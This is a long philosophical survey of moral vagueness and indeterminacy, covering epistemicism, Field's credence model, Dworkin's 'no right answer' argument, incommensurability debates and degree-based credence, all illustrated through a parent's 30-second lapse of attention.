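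Hawthorne, who defends epistemicism about morality, calls this sensitivity of meaning to usage "semantic plasticity". Epistemicists can use it to give their own reading of "determinately", on which a true sentence is determinately true if small changes in usage would not have made it express something false. "Darryl may look away for one second" passes this test. "Darryl may look away for 30 seconds" may well be true, but if so, it is not determinately true.

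The ignorance here is human ignorance. Williamson allows that creatures with far greater cognitive powers than ours might know the answer in cases that are borderline for us. Hawthorne adds that people could then learn the answer from them.

### Does ordinary logic rule out indeterminacy?

*Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* presents what Field calls Williamson's puzzle, a short argument that, if sound, would show that nothing is indeterminate. Field's example is whether Joe, a moderately wealthy man, is rich. Applied to Darryl, the argument goes as follows.

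1. Either it is permissible for Darryl to look away for 30 seconds, or it is not.
2. If it is permissible, it is a determinate fact that it is permissible, and if it is not, it is a determinate fact that it is not.
3. Therefore, there is a determinate fact about whether it is permissible.

The argument doesn't depend on the example, so it would also show that there is a fact about whether chocolate ice cream is better than coffee ice cream, and about whether Bizet and Verdi would have been French or Italian if they had been compatriots.

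Field finds the epistemicist's conclusion "beyond belief", because it blurs the distinction between questions whose answers nobody can verify and questions that have no factual answer. Science relies on this distinction. The physicists Lorentz and Einstein agreed that nobody could verify whether certain distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but they disagreed about whether there was a fact to verify. Some questions about the inside of a black hole seem factual even though they may be unanswerable. Field cannot believe that whether Joe is rich is also a factual question with an answer that nobody can know.

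Some epistemicists reply that the two kinds of question differ, because physics prevents us from seeing inside the black hole, whereas knowing the answer in a borderline case is conceptually impossible. Field thinks they are not entitled to say this. If "borderline" means that the matter is not determinate, and knowledge requires determinacy, then everyone can agree that nobody knows whether a borderline case of "rich" is rich. Epistemicists need the stronger claim that nobody could know whether a person with exactly Joe's finances is rich. But if there is a fact about it, our failure to detect it is just a limitation of our faculties.

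Williamson can accept that consequence, because he already allows for creatures without the limitation. Semantic plasticity also distinguishes the two cases, since ignorance about the black hole does not come from a word's shifting meaning. However, this distinguishes two sources of ignorance, and Field wanted to distinguish ignorance from the absence of a fact. Field's intuition is also stronger for wealth than for morality. Someone who believes that moral properties belong to the basic structure of the world may find it natural to compare Darryl's limit to the inside of a black hole.

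If the conclusion is false, we must reject one of the premises. Rejecting premise 1 means giving up the law of excluded middle wherever language might be vague, which may be everywhere. It also fails to express indeterminacy, because a person who merely declines to assert "permissible or not permissible" may be unsure whether the case is determinate.

The alternative is to keep excluded middle and reject premise 2. "It is determinately permissible" is then a stronger claim than "It is permissible", so the act can be permissible or not without being determinately either. This reply blocks the argument, but its defenders must explain "determinately" without appealing to what people could find out, because that would bring epistemicism back. Explaining it as "true on every admissible sharpening" seems circular, since the admissible sharpenings are those that respect what is determinately the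 case. They must also explain why it is misguided to wonder whether 30 seconds is permissible, given that it either is or is not. Field tries to explain both with a theory of how strongly to believe an indeterminate claim. Even without such a theory, an opponent of epistemicism has no reason to grant premise 2, which assumes what is in dispute.

### When the meaning of "permissible" does not move

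Schoenfield's main objection concerns Wright's other task, explaining why the boundary is hidden. Epistemicists must explain this because ignorance alone does not amount to vagueness. Nobody knows how many stars there are, but that doesn't make their number vague. Williamson identifies a special kind of ignorance, but his explanation works only if small changes in how people use a word change what it refers to. Robust realists have reason to deny this of "permissible", since otherwise Cheryl could settle her question about abortion with a linguistic survey.

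Hawthorne replies that the objection rests on a misunderstanding of Williamson, who holds that meaning depends on usage in a way that people cannot calculate. The complete facts about usage might guarantee that a 30-second diversion is permissible without anybody being able to infer this. Likewise, a man's measurements may settle whether he is thin even when nobody can tell from them. To work out the answer, a superhuman being would need to know the physical details of the world and exactly how meaning depends on them. Hawthorne sees nothing absurd in Cheryl trusting such a being.

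This is a good reply for borderline cases, but it doesn't answer all of Schoenfield's objection. In Schoenfield's story, Cheryl learns that her abortion is *determinately* permissible. By the epistemicist's own definition, small differences in usage don't affect a determinate case, so an ordinary survey might be enough to identify it.

Schoenfield argues that other epistemicists' explanations of the ignorance also fit morality badly. Roy Sorensen proposes that borderline truths are unknowable because nothing in the world makes them true. We know ordinary contingent truths, those that could have been false, through causal contact with whatever makes them true, and borderline truths leave us nothing to have contact with. But moral realists think moral truths are necessary and never supposed that people learn them through causal contact, so on their view the absence of such contact cannot explain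 moral ignorance.

Stephen Kearns and Ofra Magidor have some sympathy for the view that vague words get their reference by a kind of lottery. Several precise properties are candidates, and nothing except perhaps luck explains why the word refers to one of them. They acknowledge that this does not distinguish vagueness from other kinds of ignorance, since reference can be arbitrary without being vague, as when someone says "Let *n* be some natural number". Schoenfield adds a moral difficulty. If people could find out which property the word refers to, Cheryl could settle her question by learning the result of the lottery, but it is hard to see why such a result should give her any reason not to have an abortion. If they could not find out, some moral facts would be unknowable in principle.

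A realist could also keep the hidden boundary and deny that the reference of "permissible" shifts. Dougherty illustrates this with the word "orangutan". If reference magnetism ties the word to a single natural kind, nature fixes its exact limit, and there may be creatures that nobody could classify. This avoids a common complaint about epistemicism, that our messy habits of speech could hardly set the limit of "bald" at exactly 3,832 hairs. Permissibility might likewise be a single natural property with an exact limit that people cannot discern.

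Hawthorne thinks that this position may be defensible but that, on Williamson's theory, it is not an account of vagueness. If "permissible" would have kept its reference even if usage had been slightly different, our ignorance about Darryl is ordinary ignorance, like not knowing whether a certain creature is conscious. Schoenfield agrees. A robust realist can therefore believe in a hidden moral boundary without accepting semantic plasticity, but must say that Darryl's case only looked like vagueness.

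### The moral weight of one second

Epistemicism also implies that a tiny difference can separate right from wrong. In Constantinescu's example of the psychotherapist Abe, one more nanosecond with the patient could make a permissible visit impermissible. A fully informed judge would praise Abe in one case and blame him in the other, which Constantinescu considers unjust.

Hawthorne answers that the sharp line follows from ordinary logic, with or without epistemicism. Anyone who accepts that logic must choose between two attractive ideas: that permissible and impermissible acts deserve very different reactions, and that almost identical acts deserve almost identical reactions. Constantinescu supports the second idea with the general principle that things cannot differ greatly in their moral properties unless they also differ greatly in the properties on which the moral ones depend. As a counterexample,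 Hawthorne describes one possible world in which Darryl looks away for slightly less than the limit on fifty days in a row, and another in which he looks away for slightly more. The worlds are almost the same physically, but one contains fifty wrong acts that the other lacks. The same thing can happen outside morality, since fifty perfectly flat tables may differ only microscopically from fifty that are not perfectly flat.

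One way to remove the apparent injustice is to deny that blame jumps at the boundary. Hawthorne imagines a person who has always wanted a fantastic kitchen and improves an ordinary one little by little. At some moment a little extra sparkle makes it fantastic, but the person has no reason to feel suddenly prouder then. Blame for looking away might likewise grow smoothly with how long the person looks away. Hawthorne leans towards this view, which fits Dougherty's suggestion that epistemicists should give less weight to whether an act counts as permissible.

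Blame might instead jump at the line, but only modestly. Darryl doesn't know which side of the limit he is on, so staying just within it is not much to be proud of, and just exceeding it is much less bad than knowingly doing wrong. Either way, the case for calling epistemicism unjust is weak. On the smooth view, however, crossing the line makes no special difference to blame, so it is less clear why people like Cheryl should agonise over which side of it they are on.

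### Duties that nobody could know

Dougherty asks how much a person must be prepared to spend on a taxi to keep a promise to be on time. If the exact answer is $35.41 and nobody can know it, nobody can base a decision on it, and many philosophers think that moral facts must be able to guide action. Constantinescu similarly holds that a reason for a person to act must be able to form part of a justification that the person could come to know if their powers of reasoning were improved as far as possible.

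Hawthorne's reply is to derive unknowable moral truths from premises that the objectors themselves seem to accept.

1. Darryl may look away for one second.
2. He may not look away for 300 seconds.
3. Therefore, there is a number *n* such that he may look away for *n* seconds but not for *n* + 1.
4. There is no number of which any human being is in a position to know this.
5. Therefore, there is a moral truth that no human being is in a position to know.

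Anyone who doubts step 4 can restate the argument using nanoseconds as the unit of time. The argument doesn't contain the words "determinately" or "sharp", or any claim about how words get their meaning. Avoiding its conclusion would require rejecting a standard rule of inference, and Hawthorne complains that neither Dougherty nor Constantinescu proposes an alternative logic.

The derivation shows that many rivals of epistemicism must also accept that there is a last permissible second, but they can interpret this claim differently. A semantic theorist, unlike an epistemicist who believes in a hidden limit, can add that nothing settles which second it is, so no settled moral fact is hidden from us. Those who object that moral facts must be knowable can therefore restate their objection as one to settled moral facts that nobody could know.

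Hawthorne also denies that an unknowable fact is useless to someone deciding what to do. Darryl can know there is a significant chance that 30 seconds is too long. He can fear that it is, give it a fairly high credence, and take precautions by looking up after ten. Hawthorne grants, for the sake of argument, that a fact can be a person's own reason for acting only if the person knows it. But being someone's reason is only one way a fact can bear on action, and Hawthorne sees no good ground for requiring all moral facts to be able to do so in that way. This seems enough to answer the general charge that unknowable duties could make no difference to anyone, but it will not satisfy those who think a duty must be something one could knowingly fulfil.

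### Hidden boundaries in rival theories

The semantic theorist's advantage may be smaller than it looks. Even if nothing settles whether the limit is 33 or 34 seconds, there still seems to be a last duration that is determinately permissible, unless the boundary of the determinate cases is also unsettled. MacFarlane (2019), in *How to Resist Epistemicism*, generalizes this problem by separating two claims that epistemicists combine. Bivalence is the claim that every literal assertion is true or false, and Hidden Boundaries is the claim that vague words impose limits that nobody can know. MacFarlane thinks people find epistemicism hard to accept because of Hidden Boundaries, and that giving up bivalence does not get rid of hidden boundaries.

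MacFarlane's example is "tall", but the point also applies to Darryl. If "Darryl may look away for *n* seconds" is true for short durations, false for long ones and neither for those in between, then there is a last duration for which it is true, and nobody knows which one. If truth instead comes in degrees from 0 to 1, there is a last duration for which the sentence is true to degree 1, and nobody knows that either. Theorists who accept these cutoffs have to explain why nobody can know where they are, and MacFarlane argues that once they have an explanation, they might as well accept bivalence.

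MacFarlane nevertheless rejects hidden boundaries, for a reason to do with communication. People who assert something intend their hearers to recognise what they are asserting. Suppose eleven apples on a table range from 52 to 92 millimetres across. A speaker may ask for "the large apple", counting only the biggest as large, or for "a few of the large apples", and hearers will usually go along with either. The speaker rarely has an exact minimum size in mind, so there is none for the hearers to recognise. Speaker and hearers instead share a set of constraints, for instance that an apple of 84 millimetres counts as large and one of 80 does not. On MacFarlane's view, there is no more exact boundary for them to be ignorant of.

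This argument is harder to apply to moral words. People may draw the line for "large" wherever it suits their purposes, but a parent cannot simply decide that "permissible" will include four-minute diversions this afternoon. MacFarlane concedes that if a word had a single fixed threshold, speakers could communicate by referring to the threshold "whatever it might be". A realist can claim that "permissible" has such a threshold, at least once the details of the case are fixed. MacFarlane's positive proposal therefore helps less with Darryl's case than with apples, although the problem of hidden boundaries arises for both.

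### Ignorance that inquiry cannot remove

If epistemicism is true, there is an answer to whether Darryl may look away for 30 seconds, so a 50% credence that he may is the same sort of attitude as a 50% credence about how long he actually looked away. Hawthorne thinks it would be odd for someone to deliberate at length about a case they know to be borderline, since people normally deliberate in the hope of finding an answer. But they can still fear that the act is wrong and give some credence to its being wrong.

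Epistemicists therefore don't need to contrast ignorance with indeterminacy, but they still need to distinguish borderline cases from other unanswered questions. Nobody could learn from camera footage or a good moral argument whether 30 seconds is within the limit. On their view, someone who calls a case borderline is reporting a kind of ignorance that these methods cannot reduce.

A case isn't necessarily borderline just because one's credence would stay at 50% whatever one learned. The credence might also stay there if permissibility were a natural property whose exact limit humans couldn't discern, which Hawthorne counts as plain ignorance. On Williamson's theory, ignorance about a borderline case is special because it arises from the fact that a slight change in how people use "permissible" would have changed which answer was correct. To recognise a case as borderline, a person or a language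 model would have to know something about why inquiry can't settle it.

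## When is one entitled to say there is no answer rather than "I don't know"?

Someone who has weighed the arguments about a moral question and found no winner might say "I don't know" or "There is no answer". Dworkin (1996), in *Objectivity and Truth*, argues that the second is a bolder claim and needs support of its own, though it can sound more modest.

Dworkin describes a person who cannot decide whether abortion is wicked. The arguments that it is wicked seem better in some moods, the arguments that it isn't seem better in others, and reflection does not help. According to Dworkin, a great many philosophers think this person should conclude that the question has no right answer. Dworkin replies in three steps.

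1. Anyone who finds no side's arguments stronger may say "I am uncertain" without giving a further reason.
2. "I am uncertain whether abortion is wicked" is compatible with there being an answer, while "It is neither true nor false that abortion is wicked" is not.
3. Therefore, indeterminacy is a different claim from uncertainty, and it does not hold by default.

Someone undecided about abortion could conclude that it is wicked, that it is not, or that there is no answer. If they have found no good reason for any of these conclusions, they have no more right to "no answer" than to the other two. Dworkin's *No Right Answer?* (1978) makes a similar point about law. People are uncertain whether Richard III murdered the princes, but it doesn't follow that the question has no right answer.

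On Dworkin's view, anyone who claims indeterminacy needs grounds for thinking that no reason could settle the matter, and those grounds must come from the subject itself. Dworkin considers Picasso a greater artist than Braque, but denies that Picasso was a greater genius than Beethoven, a lesser one or an exact equal. He bases this denial on the theory that artists respond to particular traditions, so only very large differences in merit show up across traditions. He admits that this will not convince everybody. Similarly, anyone who says that there was no right answer to whether Antigone should have buried her brother must reject utilitarianism, which implies that there was one, even if nobody can now work it out. This fits Gamester's view that calling a moral case indeterminate is a moral judgment.

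Tormin, in *A Reply to Ronald Dworkin's Critique of Moral Skepticism*, objects that Dworkin demands more argument from people who say there is no answer than from people who take a side. On Dworkin's view, someone who studies the case for abortion and finds it convincing may say that abortion is not wrong, but someone who studies both cases with equal care and becomes convinced that neither is good enough may say only "I am uncertain". Tormin wonders what further argument this second person could give. Tormin also quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that a failed search for conclusive reasons can sometimes warrant the belief that the competing reasons are incommensurate, that is, cannot be ranked.

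Raz, however, counts a failed search as evidence only when combined with the nature of the problem and the values involved, which is close to what Dworkin asks for. A failed search is good evidence that there is no answer only if it would probably have found one, and in ethics people seldom know how probable that was. Tormin also appeals to modesty, arguing that omniscient beings would face no indeterminacy but human reason has limits. This seems to help Dworkin, because if an omniscient being would know the answer, then there is one, and humans are ignorant of it. Tormin is right that nobody should have to prove indeterminacy beyond dispute, but Dworkin does not demand this and holds all three positions to the same standard.

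### Signs of a borderline case

Dworkin treats the various forms of indeterminacy together and says little about vagueness in particular. Other philosophers have described more specific signs that a case is borderline, and some of these could supply the support Dworkin asks for.

If a case lies in the middle of a sorites series, with clear cases at both ends, there is a reason to suspect indeterminacy beyond not having found an answer. In an example Constantinescu borrows from Roy Sorensen, it is wrong to draw 5,000 millilitres of a person's blood for tests and not wrong to draw one millilitre, yet a single millilitre never seems to make the difference. The clear cases show that the question makes sense and sometimes has an answer, and the small steps suggest why there might be no answer in between.

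A scale does not by itself produce borderline cases. Height comes in degrees, but "between 100 and 200 cm high" has exact limits. Constantinescu concedes that a strict Kantian may see no borderline cases of honesty along a scale of lies told, because the first lie makes a person dishonest. People may also dispute the ends of a series. Dougherty describes a series that starts with a single-cell zygote and continues millisecond by millisecond to a three-year-old child. It seems permissible to destroy the zygote rather than a cat, but someone who believes that a zygote already has the moral status of a child will reject that starting point. For them the verdict never changes along the series, so it has no borderline cases. Whether there is a sorites series can therefore depend on one's moral views, as Dworkin would expect.

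When a case has some of the typical features of a cluster concept, such as that of a morally responsible agent, but lacks others, there may be no answer to whether the concept applies. Before calling the case indeterminate, one would have to rule out that any missing feature is essential, since the concept plainly does not apply without its essential features. It can also be unsettled whether a feature counts at all. Vasile (2010), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Indeterminacy*, reports an example from the philosopher Erik Carlson. Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every undisputed respect, but Alf has more rhetorical skill. If nothing settles whether rhetorical skill helps make someone a good philosopher, then nothing settles whether Alf is better than Beth.

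If a question stays open once everybody agrees on the facts, that also counts in favour of indeterminacy, but moral ignorance can have the same effect. To separate the two, one can suppose that one plausible moral theory is correct, see whether the case is still unclear, and then do the same with its rivals. If every theory gives a clear verdict but the verdicts differ, the doubt is about which theory is right. If the case stays unclear on all of them, doubt about theories does not explain why. An epistemicist will say that even such a case has a hidden answer. These signs are therefore evidence that a case is borderline, and calling it indeterminate also requires rejecting epistemicism.

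### Options that resist ranking

A student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France could stay with his mother, who badly needed him, or try to reach Britain and join the Free French Forces. Neither option seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, any slight improvement to one, such as a marginally safer crossing, would make it the better option, and it doesn't seem to.

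If slightly improving one of two options does not make it seem better than the other, that is evidence that the two are not equally good, but it is weaker evidence that there is no answer. Someone who cannot tell which of two large jars holds more coins will probably still be unable to tell after adding one coin to one of them, even though there is an answer. *How It All Relates* argues that one of the three standard relations (better, worse or equally good) holds in every hard comparison, but that sometimes we do not know which one and sometimes it is indeterminate which one.

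Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, argues that cases like the student's are borderline cases of "better than". We can compare staying with a range of versions of leaving, from the most dangerous and futile to the easiest and most useful. Staying is definitely better than leaving at the bottom of the range, and leaving is definitely better at the top. In between is a zone where neither option is definitely better. This zone might consist entirely of borderline cases, or it might include versions of leaving that are definitely neither better than staying, nor worse, nor equally good, which Broome calls hard incommensurateness.

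Broome's best-known argument against hard incommensurateness concerns the edges of such a zone, which it would be strange to find sharp. If they are vague, then just above the hard zone there are versions of leaving that are definitely not worse than staying but only borderline better. Broome finds this puzzling, because these versions already have an advantage over staying. He once proposed a general rule, the collapsing principle: if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. By this rule, the supposedly borderline versions are definitely better than staying, so a hard zone cannot have vague edges.

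Broome now accepts that the rule has counterexamples, such as Carlson's case of two philosophers. Beth is definitely not better than Alf, and it is unsettled whether Alf is better than Beth. The rule implies that Alf is definitely better, but he isn't. Broome still thinks the rule may hold in common cases, and he adds an argument from gradation. As the crossing gets easier, leaving seems to improve steadily relative to staying. Vagueness can explain this, because an easier crossing makes leaving better than staying on more sharpenings of "better than". Throughout a hard zone, leaving would be definitely not better than staying, so the steady improvement would apparently stop. Broome considers neither argument conclusive.

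Vasile infers from the counterexamples that in such cases the three standard relations determinately fail to hold. But refuting an argument for vagueness does not establish the rival view. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends the vagueness view without using the collapsing principle.

*Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, by Chang, argues that vagueness is the wrong explanation. Chang thinks the options in such cases are on a par, which is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, and one that can hold determinately. Chang's main objection to Broome's view is that an arbitrary decision can resolve a vague case but not a hard one. If it is vague whether Jason Statham is bald, people can resolve the question by deciding to count him as bald. But someone torn between careers in investment banking and interior design cannot resolve which is better by deciding to call banking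 better. The question is still open, and Chang calls what is left over "resolutional remainder". The same holds when little is at stake. A teacher who arbitrarily declares Timmy's finger painting more beautiful than Tommy's has not settled which is more beautiful.

Magnell (2024), in *Vague Disagreements*, replies that people who explain hard cases by vagueness need not accept that an arbitrary decision can always resolve vagueness. Darryl's case supports this reply. A city council could rule that parents in its parks may look away for up to 30 seconds, but a conscientious parent could still wonder whether 30 seconds was too long. Constantinescu makes a similar point about the legal minimum age for watching pornography. Nobody thinks that a film that would harm someone one second before their eighteenth birthday becomes harmless one second later.

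Chang anticipates a reply like this and answers that if arbitrary decisions cannot resolve vagueness in moral matters, vagueness no longer explains why those cases are hard. But vagueness still explains why Darryl's case has clear verdicts at both ends and no apparent line between them, whether or not an arbitrary decision could settle the matter. Resolutional remainder may arise for evaluative questions in general, and if so, it is not special evidence of parity.

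Chang has also argued for parity using a chain of items in which each differs only slightly from the one before, so comparability should never suddenly end. Elson (2014) replies in *Heaps and Chains* that "is comparable with" is most plausibly vague, which would make the argument another sorites.

If Broome is right, nothing settles whether it is better for Sartre's student to leave than to stay. If Chang is right and the options are on a par, "Leaving is better" is false, and the question of how the options compare has a definite answer. A person could therefore be sure that neither option is determinately better without knowing whether this is a case of indeterminacy. Different hard choices may also need different explanations. Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, doubts that vagueness in comparisons rules out incommensurability.

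### Disagreement as evidence

Moral realists sometimes use indeterminacy to explain why disputes persist. Constantinescu quotes Derek Parfit's suggestion that people who argue over whether an act is wrong may be mistaken to assume that it must be either wrong or not wrong. Even if indeterminacy explains some lasting disputes, a dispute's persistence doesn't by itself show that the question has no answer.

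Russ Shafer-Landau objects that, for a realist, indeterminacy would not make ideal reasoners disagree. People who knew every relevant fact and reasoned perfectly would also know which questions had no answer. They would agree that these questions were indeterminate, as ordinary people soon do about whether a one-year-old cat is a kitten. Shafer-Landau therefore distinguishes disagreeing, which requires opposite judgments, from merely failing to agree on a verdict of "wrong" or "not wrong".

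Constructivists hold that moral truth depends on what idealised reasoners would conclude. As Vasile explains, they can make the stronger claim that a question is indeterminate because such reasoners would remain divided over it. But a dispute between actual people does not show that idealised reasoners would be divided.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) says that the issues most plausibly considered vague are often not the ones competent people dispute most fiercely. If the fiercely disputed issues were indeterminate, these people would probably notice and avoid forming confident beliefs about them. So a fierce dispute among competent people may even count slightly against indeterminacy. The entry also mentions that too little systematic reflection can keep a dispute going even when the question has an answer.

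Calm acceptance of different verdicts is somewhat better evidence that a question has no answer. Vasile contrasts two people who face the same choice and decide differently, each only for themselves, with two people who each add that it would be unreasonable for anyone to decide otherwise. Only the second pair must be disagreeing. If well-informed people hesitate over a case and don't think a neighbour who leans the other way is mistaken, they are treating it much as they would treat the cat. But people who share the same ignorance may also hesitate, so this pattern is weak evidence unless the case shows other signs of being borderline.

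### How sure one can be that a case is borderline

Nobody can say which is the first borderline second in Darryl's case. Vagueness about which cases are borderline is called higher-order vagueness. Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, quotes an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett. There is no definite line between hills and mountains. Suppose we introduce the word "eminence" for things that are neither definitely hills nor definitely mountains. Some things will still be neither definitely hills nor definitely eminences, and Dummett thought this would go on without end.

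Not everyone accepts the endless series, and Wright calls higher-order vagueness an illusion in the title of a paper. In *Higher-Order Vagueness*, Bolton (2018) says it follows from a traditional definition of vagueness, on which a vague word has borderline cases and no knowable sharp boundaries. Bolton finds several problems with this consequence and argues that the definition is wrong.

The practical difficulty arises even without an endless series. A thoughtful parent who has no doubt that 30 seconds is borderline may be unable to say whether 12 seconds is borderline or plainly permissible. Dworkin's distinction then applies again. There may be a fact about whether 12 seconds is borderline that the parent doesn't know, or there may be no such fact, and the parent's hesitation doesn't show which. Someone who calls a case indeterminate should therefore consider how sure they are of that.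 They can reasonably be more confident about a case in the middle of a series than about one near the edge of the unclear zone.

### Thirty seconds and the death penalty

In the case of Darryl's 30 seconds, the claim that there is no answer is well supported. The series has clear cases at both ends, and 30 seconds is well inside the unclear range between them. The doubt remains even when one knows all the details, and it arises on any moral view that lets parents look away "briefly". A view that forbids every avoidable risk to a child would give a clear verdict, but it would also forbid glancing away for one second, which counts against it. The version of utilitarianism that always requires the most pleasure possible would give a clear verdict too, so anyone who says there is no answer must reject it as well as epistemicism. These are substantial commitments, but they are the kind of grounds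 Dworkin asks for.

Informed people have long disagreed about whether a state may execute a convicted murderer. Some of the doubt is factual, since people disagree about whether executions deter crime. If they settled this, a theory that judges laws only by their consequences might give a clear verdict, and a theory that forbids the state to kill prisoners gives one regardless. Someone still torn between these theories is morally ignorant, and has no reason so far to think that the question is indeterminate.

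A sorites series is hard to find for the death penalty. One could order crimes from shoplifting to mass murder, but only one end of the series is undisputed. It is clearly wrong to execute someone for shoplifting, while opponents of the death penalty deny that it is permissible even for mass murder. One might argue instead that there is no answer because justice for the victims and the value of the murderer's life cannot be ranked. That claim needs an argument, and as Dworkin points out about choosing between two ways of life, the fact that there are many values does not show that they cannot be ranked. Without such an argument, a person who cannot decide is entitled to say only "I don't know".

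The debate may still include borderline cases. If the correct view allowed execution only for "exceptionally cruel" murders, some murders would be borderline cases of exceptional cruelty. A person could recognise this without knowing whether that view was correct.

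## How confident should one be in a claim one takes to be indeterminate?

Suppose a parent knows every detail of Darryl's case and is certain that it is indeterminate whether he may look away for 30 seconds. How confident should she be that he may look away? She could reject the claim, suspend judgment about it or be half confident in it. Philosophers call this the question of the cognitive role of indeterminacy.

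Williams (2014), in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival*, argues that anyone who calls a claim indeterminate should also tell listeners how confident to be in it. Otherwise, listeners don't know what to do with their own belief in the claim. The answer also affects how plausible it is to call something indeterminate. For example, some philosophers hold that it is indeterminate whether a coin now spinning in the air will land heads. This sounds reasonable if people may still be half confident of heads, but very strange if they must give heads no credence.

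Of the four main answers, three allow the parent to be 50% confident, for different reasons, and the fourth has her give no credence to either side.

### Ordinary probability

Epistemicists think the parent's question has a hidden answer, so she should treat it like any other question she cannot settle. Her credences should obey the laws of probability, so her credences in *p* and not-*p* should sum to 1. If nothing inclines her toward either side, she should give each 0.5.

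The same laws apply if she is also unsure of the facts. Suppose she thinks Darryl is equally likely to have looked away for 5 seconds, which is plainly permissible, or for 30. Her credence that he acted permissibly should then be (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75. She can combine the two doubts in one calculation because both count as ignorance on this view. The view needs no new theory of belief, but its answer is only as plausible as the claim that a hidden boundary exists.

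### Credence only in what is determinate

In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field describes an idealised believer to explain why it is misguided to wonder whether 30 seconds is permissible, even though by classical logic it either is or is not.

The description starts from an ordinary probability function P, which covers claims about what is determinate as well as other claims. Let *Dp* stand for "determinately *p*". The believer's actual credence in a claim, Q, is the probability that the claim is determinately true:

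Q(*p*) = P(*Dp*)

P is only a device for calculating Q. Field does not suppose that it represents anything in the believer's mind.

Every claim is determinately true, determinately false or neither. If P gives these possibilities the values *t*, *f* and *i*, which sum to 1, then Q(*p*) = *t* and Q(not-*p*) = *f*. Therefore:

Q(*p*) + Q(not-*p*) = 1 − *i*

The two credences add up to less than 1 by *i*, the degree to which the believer takes *p* to be indeterminate. For the parent who is certain that Darryl looked away for 30 seconds, *i* is 1, so she gives 0 to both "permissible" and "not permissible". If she thought it equally likely that he had looked away for 5 seconds or four minutes, *i* would be 0 and she would give 0.5 to each, so that they sum to 1 as probability theory requires. If the two equally likely possibilities were 5 and 30 seconds, she would give 0.5 to "permissible" and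 0 to "not permissible".

Rejectionism is the view that someone sure that *p* is indeterminate should give credence 0 to *p* and 0 to its negation. This is compatible with classical logic, since Field's believer is still fully confident that the diversion is either permissible or not. "*p* or not-*p*" is a logical truth, so it is determinate, and Q gives it 1. Only the usual rule for adding probabilities fails, because each side has credence 0 and the disjunction has credence 1. Field thinks people find it odd to accept "*p* or not-*p*" and refuse to speculate about *p* because they assume that anyone who accepts classical logic must also distribute their credence classically.

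The model also helps with the excluded-middle argument for epistemicism. The parent fully accepts its first premise, that the diversion is either permissible or not. If "if" has its meaning in elementary logic, she gives no credence to the second premise, that whichever holds is a determinate fact. But in everyday speech, our confidence in "if *p* then *q*" seems to match how likely we think *q* is given *p*. On that reading, anyone who gives "It is permissible" any credence gives full credence to "If it is permissible, it is determinately permissible". So the premise can seem obvious, even though this reading makes the argument invalid. Field similarly explains why the steps in the sorites paradox are appealing. Given that *n* seconds is determinately permissible, it is very likely that *n* + 1 seconds is too.

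On this model, "determinately permissible" and "permissible" always get the same credence, which seems wrong at first because "determinately permissible" is the stronger claim. Field replies that one can disbelieve the two claims to different degrees. The parent gives credence 0 to "The diversion is not permissible", but she can be certain that it is not determinately permissible.

Higher-order vagueness can make one's credences that an act is determinately permissible, determinately impermissible or indeterminate sum to less than 1. Suppose the parent is considering 12 seconds, and P assigns 0.6 to the claim that it is determinately permissible, 0.2 to the claim that it is determinately a borderline case, and 0.2 to the claim that it is unsettled whether it is determinately permissible or borderline. Her credence, Q, is then 0.6 that 12 seconds is determinately permissible, 0 that it is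 determinately impermissible and 0.2 that it is indeterminate. These sum to 0.8 because Q assigns no credence to what is itself unsettled.

A sum below 1 does not always come from indeterminacy. People often lack exact credences about determinate matters too, and the philosopher Isaac Levi represents such people by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. If someone can say only that the probability of rain is between 0.3 and 0.6, their lowest probabilities are 0.3 for rain and 0.4 for no rain, which sum to 0.7.

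Field replies that the two shortfalls behave differently in compound claims. Q obeys a law from Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions, on which the credence in "*p* or *q*" must be at least the credence in *p* plus the credence in *q* minus the credence in "*p* and *q*". Lowest values can break this law. Let *p* be "This fair coin will land heads", and let *q* be "It will land heads if and only if it is raining in Lima", where the probability of rain in Lima is between 0.2 and 0.8 and is independent of the coin. Both *p* and *q* have a probability of exactly 0.5. The lowest value for "*p* and *q*" is 0.1, so Shafer's law would require at least 0.9 for "*p* or *q*", but the lowest value for "*p* or *q*" is 0.6.

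Field also thinks that having an exact credence is optional when a matter is determinate but misguided when it is indeterminate. In *Decision making under indeterminacy*, Williams separates the two cases less firmly, modelling the right attitude to indeterminate claims on imprecise credence.

The main objection to rejectionism is that it gives the wrong result in many cases where people speak of indeterminacy. Santorio and Williams (2022), in *Indeterminacy and Triviality*, give the example of someone who expects to catch a train this afternoon. If the future is open, it is indeterminate whether she will, but she is uncertain about it and plans accordingly instead of rejecting the claim that she will catch the train. They add that it may be indeterminate whether a future person will be oneself, and that having some credence that the person will be seems central to caring about one's future.

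These examples are strong, but they are not borderline cases of vague words. Someone could be a rejectionist about Darryl's 30 seconds but not about trains, by treating the two as different kinds of indeterminacy. They would have to defend the claim that the parent should find "He may look away" no more credible at 30 seconds than at four minutes. That is hard to believe when the parent feels drawn to both verdicts.

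Field also sometimes represents the attitude by the whole interval from 0 to 1, which most people would read as agnosticism. Santorio and Williams think that in Field's work the interval is better understood as the lowest degree of confidence.

### Matching credence to degree of determinacy

Another way to deal with the 30 seconds is to say that indeterminacy comes in degrees. *Degree supervaluational logic* (Williams 2010) examines a view of this kind, which draws on work by David Lewis, Hans Kamp and Dorothy Edgington. On this view, a claim's degree of determinacy is the proportion of sharpenings on which it is true, and one's credence should match it.

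Suppose there are ten equally good sharpenings of "permissible", which set Darryl's limit at each whole number of seconds from 25 to 34. "He may look away for 30 seconds" is true on the five sharpenings that set the limit at 30 or more, so the parent's confidence in it should be 0.5. It should be 0.8 for 27 seconds, 0.2 for 33 and 1 for 5. Her confidence falls gradually as the time increases, which seems right. If she is also unsure how long he looked away, she can average over the possibilities. If 5 and 30 seconds are equally likely, her confidence that what he did was permissible should be 0.75.

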